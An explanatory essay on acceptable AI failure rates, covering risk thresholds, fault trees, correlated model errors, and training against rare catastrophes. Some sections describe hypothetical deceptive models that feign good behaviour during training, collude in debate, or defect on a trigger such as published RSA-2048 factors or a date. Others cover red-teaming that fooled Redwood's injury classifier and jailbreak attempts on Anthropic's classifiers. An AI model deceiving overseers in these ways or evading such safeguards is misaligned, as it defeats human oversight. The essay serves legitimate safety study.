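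Shipping regulators used a more systematic method. They worked out how much economic benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, estimating the benefit from company revenues, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may leave out many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries.

Aviation is the example people most often give AI developers. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, gives the rate in modern commercial aviation as about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Barak thinks AI will be harder to make safe than aviation.

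Deaths per passenger-kilometre in flying took about 50 years to fall by a factor of 100, which is equivalent to halving every seven and a half years. At that pace, AI would become only about two and a half times safer in ten years, but Barak expects it to change as much over a decade as transport would if it went from bicycles to spaceships.

Aviation regulators can track a single outcome, whether the aircraft landed safely, but a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, including misuse, misinformation and harm that the system causes on its own.

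The second reason is much weaker for a narrow tool. The triage service can define what an error is and count its errors, much as an airline counts crashes. The first reason still applies if the developer replaces the underlying model every few months, because one model's safety record may be poor evidence of how safe the next one is.

### Capability thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems, rarely set a target failure rate. They mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might decide that a model needs stronger security once it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that developers still usually relied on such thresholds. Some developers halt development or release when a model reaches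 a threshold, while others attach a specific set of safeguards to each level.

A capability threshold identifies what a model could help someone do, but not the probability that anyone will do it. That also depends on how many people want to, whether they can get access to the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues contrast it with a *risk threshold*, which limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In their example, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They don't specify either amount, so their paper gives the form of the requirement but not the level.

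They see three advantages in risk thresholds. A risk threshold is about harm to the public, which is what a regulator cares about, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. Thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons can be expressed in the same unit, so a developer can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. And a company that sets the limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

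They add that the limit should apply to the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The main disadvantage of risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, while developers can test capabilities fairly well. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold first, use it to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when deciding whether to release a model.

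Suppose a government will accept an AI model raising the annual chance of a biological attack by one in 10,000, and its intelligence agencies believe that 20 groups would attempt one. The model could then raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in 200,000. Experts would have to judge which test results correspond to that much help, and the developer would use those results as its capability threshold. A threshold based only on the model's ability would leave out the number of groups, which matters just as much.

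AI developers have been slow to state how much risk they will tolerate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that, in the long term, they express this as probability multiplied by severity, and reports that none had done so explicitly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's policy at 0% on this point because it referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI safety frameworks for not addressing how safe is safe enough for the public.

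Part of the difficulty is technical. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuclear and aerospace methods assume engineers can list the ways a system may fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. The paper compares two proposed replacements. One breaks representative scenarios, such as a cyberattack, into steps and estimates the risk of each scenario. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each event changes the probability of others, to decide where to set a threshold. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current method.

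### A ceiling on the risk of extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has proposed a figure for the acceptable risk of human extinction. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports his pre-trial testimony of December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Russell said that people would accept a risk closer to one in 100 million per year as reasonable, and that the risk should be comparable to the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, or lower.

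With eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million risk of extinction each year amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year. Each person's risk is 100 times lower than the level British regulators regard as broadly acceptable, so someone who considered only that risk could find Russell's ceiling too strict. The argument for the ceiling is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. Koessler and colleagues name the value of future generations as one of the judgements that make it hard to agree on an acceptable level.

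Russell's comparison with current risks needs more care. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he contrasted AI with European nuclear power plants, whose risk of failure must stay below one in 10 million a year, and concluded that AI developers were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". If the chance of extinction is between 10% and 50%, that factor fits his own ceiling of one in 100 million better than the nuclear limit. The ceiling is a yearly limit, but the risk estimates, as Mint reports them, have no stated period, so the factor means little until someone states one. A 20% risk spread evenly over 20 years, for example, would be about 1.1% a year, which is still roughly a million times the ceiling.

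Koessler and colleagues largely accept the objection that any number for an unprecedented harm is a guess. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and some dangers may not have occurred to anyone. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know more about what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model can also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Russell himself testified that putting a percentage on the risk of extinction is very difficult because people don't understand how these systems work. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision.

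Koessler and colleagues reply that developers already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down. Choosing a capability threshold also involves guessing how dangerous the capability is, and stating that guess as a number at least lets other people dispute it. Because risk estimates are poor, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them. For instance, crossing a threshold could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

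They also suggest dividing an estimate among separate assessors, so that no one person can easily manipulate the result. For a biological weapon, different people could estimate the effect of AI on devising it, obtaining the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. The result would still be uncertain. If each of the five estimates is too low by a factor of two, and they are multiplied together, the result is too low by a factor of 32.

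The objection matters less when the estimate is far from the limit. If an estimate of a 1% annual risk of extinction is 1,000 times too high, the true risk is still 1,000 times Russell's ceiling. A rough guess can therefore be enough to conclude that a system is too dangerous. It can't show that a system meets a limit of one in 100 million, because if an estimate at that limit were 1,000 times too low, the true risk would be one in 100,000. For now, Russell's ceiling is more useful as a reason to withhold approval than as a standard that a developer could prove it had met.

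### What current rules require

Most rules that apply to AI require a developer to follow a process and judge the remaining risk acceptable, and few specify a failure rate.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed such code for frontier models. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is relevant only to providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", so it would not cover the maker of a narrow triage tool. Commitment 4, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires developers who sign to specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether their model meets them, and use the result to decide whether to proceed.

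CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable levels based on the model's capabilities. Developers must set these levels in advance, so they can't relax them just before a release, but they choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could therefore follow the code equally well while one accepts ten times as much risk as the other.

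The code also requires a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it must allow for the model becoming more capable after its assessment, tests failing to reveal its full abilities, and people circumventing its safeguards. They found that developers often leave the margin out.

Older industries have numerical reliability targets, but these don't transfer directly to learned models. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, for instance, doesn't cover software errors. The rules for medical devices and other high-risk uses leave the acceptable level of risk to judgement. The EU's AI Act will require that the remaining risk of a high-risk AI system "is judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figure. The maker of the triage tool would have to set its own target.

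| Rule or proposal | What it sets | Does it contain a number for failure or harm? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA rules for aircraft systems | A failure rate for physical parts, and development procedures for software | Yes, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | A relative target | No, the comparison is with careful and competent drivers |
| FDA evaluation of devices in trials | A process that weighs malfunction, harm and exposure | No general limit |
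| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A process and a judgement of acceptability | No |
| EU code of practice | A process, with capability levels that the developer chooses | No |
| Frontier developers' own policies | Mostly capability thresholds | Rarely |
| Koessler and colleagues' proposal | The form of a risk threshold | No, they leave the level to regulators and companies |
| Russell's proposal | A ceiling on extinction risk | Yes, about 10⁻⁸ per year |

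Aviation regulators decide how often a catastrophic failure is tolerable, whereas frontier AI developers mostly decide this for themselves. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make this choice, but encourage companies to start experimenting without waiting for them. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell said he wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. In a September 2026 NDTV interview, *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared such requirements to a barrier across a track, which a developer may cross only after showing that its system is safe, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. He contrasted this with slowing down, which he likened to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60.

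## Dividing the target among the model, its safeguards and people

The triage service's limit of one error in 100,000 uses applies to the final priority a patient receives, so it covers the whole service. The model alone can err more often than that if something else catches most of its mistakes before a patient acts on them. Somebody has to decide how reliable each part must be, which engineers call *allocation*.

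### Fault trees

Engineers often work out an allocation with a *fault tree*, a diagram that has the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes branching out below. The causes can combine in two ways:

- **Any one suffices.** If each cause can produce the event by itself, their probabilities roughly add up, as long as they are small.
- **All must fail.** If the event needs every cause at once, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

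In the triage example, the event at the top is that a patient who needs urgent care gets too low a priority. Suppose the model makes this error once in 1,000 uses, and a second program checks its answers and misses one in 100 of these errors. The patient comes to harm only if both fail, so the rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. This meets the target exactly, although neither program comes close to it alone.

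Meeting the target exactly leaves no room for failures from any other branch. If a software fault also sends an urgent patient's result to the wrong person once in a million uses, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 10% above the target. Halving the model's error rate has the same effect as halving the check's miss rate, so the service could make up the difference by improving whichever program is cheaper to improve.

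The multiplication fails if the two programs share a weakness. Suppose both learned from records in which doctors often overlooked heart attacks in young women, and the check therefore always misses one tenth of the model's errors. It still misses one in 100 of the rest, so the rate is

10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁴

This rate is eleven times the target. Over 10 million uses a year, it means 1,090 errors and about 11 deaths instead of one. A *common-cause failure* occurs when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, and the fault tree needs a separate branch for it that bypasses the check. Improving the check outside the blind spot would hardly help, because the rate would still be 10⁻⁴ even if the check caught every other error. The service would have to remove most of the blind spot or find a model that errs only once in about 11,000 uses.

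The check's supplier could truthfully report a 1% miss rate from tests on mistakes its engineers invented, but the service's operators need to know what share of this particular model's errors the check misses.

### Separately written programs that fail together

The best-known evidence on independence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program and the system takes a majority vote. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

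John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 trial inputs, so that the trials would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs, compared its 241 results per input with those of a reference program, and counted any difference as a failure.

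Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of these cases.

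Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, criticised the experiment, as did several of his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections that the programming process was casual, the task small and the 200 trials inadequate, and that a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted faults in the code without testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, which is enough to defeat a vote. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since analysed 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

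That account comes from one side of the dispute, but Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, also consider the evidence against independence extensive. They stress that diversity still brings large benefits. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three voting programs had an average failure rate of 0.00004, more than 17 times lower than that of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.0000015, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a failure rate about 27 times too low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the far lower failure rates that life-critical software needs.

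Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Twenty-three models each wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the trials. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent. Ron and colleagues trace many of these joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Changing the programming language made little difference. By Shape of Code's count, joint failures occurred on 426 inputs among the Pascal programs, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs, so nearly the same inputs caused joint failures in all three groups.

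Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The rest must have averaged about 416 failures each, so an operator who happened to choose one of them would have done no better, on average, than with a single program.

### Using one language model to check another

If the triage service uses a language model, it might use another company's model as the check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched one third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both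 the model and the check with more accurate ones might therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the check misses.

The check's miss rate depends on both the 60% figure and how often the check is wrong when the model is wrong. Suppose the check answers each triage question on its own and raises an alarm if it disagrees with the model. It then misses an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If the check is wrong in 20% of the cases that the model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, it misses 12% of the model's errors, while the service's allocation allows 1%.

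Adding more models does not necessarily make a system more reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the vote often went to a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small sample, that models from different companies gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, so high confidence does not rule out a shared mistake. These experiments used examination questions, and their percentages may not apply to patients, but they give a service good reason to measure how often its models make the same mistakes before it relies on a second model.

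### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

AI developers also use *defence in depth*, combining techniques for making a model behave as people intend in the hope that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows how much the benefit depends on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

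Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven *failure modes*, or conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Three techniques that are cheap to use share almost all of theirs. They are training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail in any of these conditions:

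- The model's abilities grow very large or increase very suddenly.
- The model learns early in its training to feign good behaviour.
- Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but not if the two systems collude. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Collusion does not affect this technique, but a deceptive model might evade it. Both can still fail if good behaviour does not carry over to new situations. Every technique in the comparison has this weakness except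 *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it.

Their comparison relies on argument rather than experiment, and they call it exploratory. Some of its entries are unsettled. For example, in their table, deception and collusion do not threaten *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, but in their text, both might. The comparison also gives no probabilities for shared failure modes, so an assessor can use it to decide where a fault tree needs a common-cause branch, but not to estimate that branch's probability.

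### A complex channel and a simple one

Safeguards can fail together even if their designers share no misconception, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1% of patients have confusing symptoms, and two diagnostic programs each fail on 10% of those patients and on nobody else. Both programs fail on one patient in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). Each program has an overall failure rate of one in 1,000, so multiplying the two rates would give one joint failure in a million. That figure is too low because when one program fails, the patient is probably a hard case, and the other program is more likely to fail too.

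*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) describes a design that avoids this problem. Its example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, or *channels*, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was perfect, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and an engineer might reasonably argue that its design contains no faults. A regulator who wouldn't accept this as certain might still accept it with, say, 99% confidence.

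An assessor can multiply these two numbers. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that if the simple channel has any flaw, it fails whenever the complex one does. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails on a particular demand and the simple channel is flawed:

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is flawed)

The simple channel either has a flaw or doesn't, whatever demand arrives, so a hard demand cannot make a flaw more likely. With the figures above, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

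This figure is an average over what the assessor doesn't know. There is a 99% chance that design faults will never make the pair fail and a 1% chance that they will make it fail on up to one demand in 1,000. If many power stations used the same design, a flaw in it would affect all of them.

The assessor also has to estimate both probabilities, and the errors may be linked. For instance, an assessor who has misunderstood what the reactor needs may be too confident in both channels. Littlewood and Rushby show that under plausible assumptions an assessor can allow for this with three estimates instead of two. Burns and Littlewood extend the argument to systems that run continuously and have to meet deadlines, such as flight controls. They argue that the two estimates can be independent if engineers check one channel by measurement and the other by analysing its code. But if the engineers set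 a deadline too late for stable flight, both channels can meet it and the aircraft may still crash.

In an AI system, the complex channel would be the learned model, and the simple one could be a short piece of ordinary code. This suits a drug pump, where a few lines of code can refuse any dose above a fixed maximum and engineers can check those lines thoroughly. But a dose below the maximum may still kill a patient with weak kidneys, and the code would not stop that dose even if it had no faults.

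The design suits triage less well. A rule that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital would be easy to check, but it would miss heart attacks that cause no chest pain. It would also send in many people with indigestion, and when either channel can raise an alarm by itself, these false alarms add to those from the other channel.

### People as a safeguard

A person who reviews a system's output also misses some errors, and the fault tree should include that miss rate. Suppose nurses replace the triage service's checking program, and a nurse who reads a case carefully misses one error in 100. This would meet the target if nurses always read carefully. However, people may accept a computer's answer without properly checking it, a tendency called *automation bias*. If nurses accept the tool's answer unread in one case in ten, they miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%, of its errors. The service's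 error rate is then 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, the same as with the shared blind spot.

The workload makes this more likely. At one minute each, reviewing the tool's 27,000 patients a day takes 450 hours, or 56 nurses working eight-hour shifts. Each nurse reviews 480 cases per shift and sees an error about once every two shifts. A nurse who has agreed with the tool several hundred times in a row has little reason to expect the next answer to be wrong. If the model improves, its errors become rarer, and the nurses may catch a smaller share of them.

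The service could reduce the nurses' work by sending them only the cases the model marks as uncertain. But if those cases contain 80% of the errors, the other 20% of errors reach patients unreviewed. The error rate then cannot fall below 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 20 times the target, however careful the nurses are.

Nurses would probably judge cases more independently of the tool if they recorded their own view before seeing its answer, though this takes longer. The service can also estimate their miss rate by mixing in cases the model is known to have got wrong. Even careful reviewers may share the model's blind spots if it learned from records written by people with the same training. Knight and Leveson similarly suggest that people who write software tests are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers.

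### Making failures less harmful

An operator can also meet a limit on harm by reducing the damage each error does. Suppose the triage tool tells every patient who has to wait which new symptoms mean they should go straight to hospital, and this advice cuts the share of errors that are fatal from 1% to 0.1%. The service can then tolerate an error rate of 10⁻⁴, which is almost enough to cover the shared blind spot.

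Restricting an AI agent's permissions is often the most dependable way to limit the damage it can do. If a bank's payment system caps an agent's spending at £100 a day, the agent can lose at most £100 a day, whether it misreads an invoice or follows an attacker's instructions. The limit must be outside the agent's control, unlike Replit's code freeze.

Making actions reversible also helps, although a system that keeps deleted files for 30 days may not protect a company that checks its files only once a year.

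Many systems can also stop when something goes wrong. The dispute over N-version programming was partly about whether stopping counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors at the same time, because otherwise it can withhold an answer. Knight and Leveson objected that, by this standard, a program could be made arbitrarily reliable by aborting every time. Stopping is useful only if it leads to a *safe state*. A reactor usually has one, because either protection system can shut it down. An aircraft in flight does not, and neither does a pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure, since switching it off may be as deadly as an overdose.

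Whether a safe state exists can also depend on how many people need it at once. The triage tool can safely pass one puzzling patient to a nurse. But if it shuts down and all 27,000 of the day's patients go to nurses, many could wait too long unless the service has enough nurses ready.

When stopping is unsafe, another system has to take over the essential work. Littlewood and Rushby mention military aircraft with a basic "get you home" system, and pacemakers with simple hardware that backs up their more complex software. The fault tree needs one branch for failures of the backup and another for failures to switch to it.

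## Training a model to avoid rare catastrophic failures

Once an allocation has set how often the learned model may fail, developers have to train the model to meet that standard. Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss, which removes common mistakes but can leave rare ones, however harmful they are.

### Why ordinary training leaves rare failures in place

A rare failure may never come up in training. Suppose a triage model goes wrong on a combination of symptoms that one patient in a million has. A training set of 100,000 records has only about a 10% chance of including such a patient. If it doesn't, nothing in the training pushes the model towards the right answer for that case.

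Even if the case appears in the training data, it hardly affects the average loss. Suppose an ordinary record has a loss of 0.3 and the fatal mistake has a loss of 10. In a set of a million records, correcting the mistake lowers the average loss by 0.00001. Cutting the loss on every other record by 1% lowers it by 0.003, or 300 times as much. Developers can give dangerous mistakes extra weight, but this doesn't help with cases that aren't in the data.

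Even if the inputs in use match those in training, a clean record in training proves less than it seems to. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post based on research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, considers a model that behaves acceptably for *n* steps of training and then takes *m* steps in use, with the same unknown failure rate throughout. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

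*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After a million training steps without a catastrophic failure, the chance of one is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and 50% over the next million. The model is fairly safe only if it is used for far fewer steps than it was trained for.

### Christiano's three techniques

When Christiano argued for worst-case guarantees in 2018, he described three techniques for pursuing them and the main obstacles to each.

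*Adversarial training* means searching for inputs on which a model fails badly and training the model on them. Christiano's earlier hardening loop is an ideal version that searches exhaustively, but a real search can always miss something. As an illustration, he supposes that the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year-long search would then reach the 24th failure, and a search 1,000 times as long would find only ten more. If a million copies of the system ran for a year after release, they would together reach the 44th, so users would encounter 20 failures that the year-long search had missed. Christiano considers this kind of outcome inevitable because nature is far more complex than any training procedure.

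He suggests making the adversary's job easier. Researchers could study the model's internal workings to guide the search, or let the adversary alter some of them directly. They could also count it as a failure if the model reasons in a way that looks likely to be catastrophic in other situations.

*Verification* means proving mathematically that no input makes the system behave badly. Such proofs are extremely difficult for large neural networks, and they require a precise definition of bad behaviour. An engineer can precisely define a limit of 10 milligrams an hour for a drug pump, but not a limit that rules out any dose a good doctor would consider dangerous. Christiano's partial answer is to train a slow, careful model of the human overseer and use its judgements as the definition.

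One reader objected that a proof would probably require running this model far more often than training does, and that each run would take a lot of compute. Christiano replied that verification might add little to the total compute if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the main task is hard. The reader agreed that the extra compute was not clearly an obstacle.

*Transparency* means examining a model's internal workings to predict when it would fail. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Behavioural tests might suggest that the humans always cooperate, but examining their brains might reveal that they cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise. Such inspection becomes harder as models become more capable than the people studying them.

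If developers repeatedly train away the failures they can understand, they may be left with a model whose remaining failures they can't recognise. Christiano thought developers should treat one visible catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great confidence in their methods.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Sometimes an adversary can tell that a model would fail in a certain situation but can't produce an input that triggers the failure. In Christiano's example, a deceptive model could behave well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. No adversary could write that input during training, but the model would misbehave if someone published the factors years later. A model could also use the date as its signal to misbehave.

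*Relaxed adversarial training* lets the adversary describe an input instead of creating it. The description, called a *pseudo-input*, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano wanted it to be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input that exposes a bad model, and easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. This rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

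*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes weighting each description of a situation by the chance that the situation will arise. If that chance is one in 1,000 and the model would then misbehave half the time, the risk is one in 2,000, and training penalises the model accordingly. But somebody has to estimate both probabilities for situations that nobody can create. The post proposes that a strengthened version of the same model do this, with people involved at least at the start. A deceptive model might then approve its own deception, so developers could instead use an older version that they still trust to do the checking.

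*Latent adversarial training* is a more concrete version. The adversary changes some of the numbers inside a neural network while it processes an input, and the developers train the network to behave well anyway. The adversary doesn't need the factors of RSA-2048 if it can find and make the internal change that they would cause. However, an adversary with too much freedom can force any output, so the developers have to limit how many numbers it changes, by how much, and how close to the output. The researcher who described the idea on a forum expected it to fail against a model that was already robustly deceptive. A commenter doubted that finding useful internal changes would be easier than finding bad inputs.

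### Redwood's story filter

Redwood Research tried adversarial training with concrete inputs in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds another, which must not describe an injury. One language model proposed sentences, and a second model, the classifier, scored how likely each was to contain an injury. The system rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold and tried again. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, so a catastrophic failure occurred when the classifier passed a sentence that contained an injury. Human contractors acted as the catastrophe oracle by labelling the examples.

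The team trained its first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly harmless, based on fan fiction. It then carried out three rounds of attacks and added the results to the training data:

- Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand that the classifier scored as safe.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these snippets.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

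Each time, the team removed an equal number of ordinary snippets, so any improvement would come from the kind of example rather than the number of examples.

Ziegler and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that nobody had designed to fool them, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original classifier missed two injurious snippets, and the three classifiers trained after each round of attacks missed three, two and two. The false negative rate, the share of injurious snippets that a classifier passed as safe, was about 0.1% for all four.

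The strict threshold can explain this low rate, but adversarial training can't, because the original classifier did just as well without it. The system rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, so each classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. This did little damage because the generator could write another sentence. In paired comparisons, human judges preferred the filtered sentences about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

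Few other tasks can tolerate so many false alarms. If 2% of the triage tool's patients needed urgent care and the tool wrongly marked a quarter of the rest as urgent, it would create almost 2.5 million unnecessary urgent cases a year. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to the threshold and leave open whether the same approach would work on other writing tasks.

Adversarial training made deliberate attacks slower. With the rewriting tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 95% confidence interval for the 44-minute average is 31 to 67 minutes. Snippets that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, so the training probably introduced few new weaknesses.

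A classifier that looks very reliable in a random sample can still be very weak under attack. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 snippets, at a cost of $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

### Why Redwood revised its verdict

A few months after its first public account of the project, Redwood Research published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team wrote that it "fell well short" of its aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training hadn't made them rarer. The team also called the tone of its first account "too positive" and regretted giving a misleading impression.

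Some of the remaining failures were blatant. In one snippet, which took about 40 minutes to construct, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. The classifier had also learned little from the tool-assisted attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it rated more than 99% of a held-out set of snippets from these attacks as harmless, although people had labelled most snippets of this kind as containing an injury.

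Redwood Research offered several explanations:

- The classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.
- Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone's throat had been slit the day before. The classifier therefore had little practice with blatant injuries.
- The team updated the classifier only once while collecting tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using the same tricks.
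- The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of the injuries.
- A classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence. The team would have preferred a task in which a model needs skill to cause a catastrophe, which is closer to Christiano's malign failures.

The team didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work, because its own choices could explain the disappointing result.

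A commenter on the first account had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. If each round doubled the search time, it would take about 12 more rounds to get from 26 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours. Someone replying on Redwood's behalf argued that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were too few for a model of that size, and that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence. Another commenter recommended a task where false alarms also matter, so that a very strict threshold would no longer be an easy solution and differences between classifiers would be easier to measure.

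### Safeguard classifiers since 2025

AI companies now use classifiers in a similar way, to stop people from getting a language model's help with weapons. They are especially concerned about *universal jailbreaks*, methods of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's system, which has one classifier for users' requests and another for the model's answers. Language models generated much of the training data from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, as well as new attacks to train the classifiers on.

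Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated combined 4,720 hours, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its strictness reduced its usefulness even more than in the case of Redwood's filter.

A later version, designed to block help with chemical weapons, was far more practical. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of attacks in a held-out test set, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The test was automated, so it didn't show how long the new version would withstand determined human attackers.

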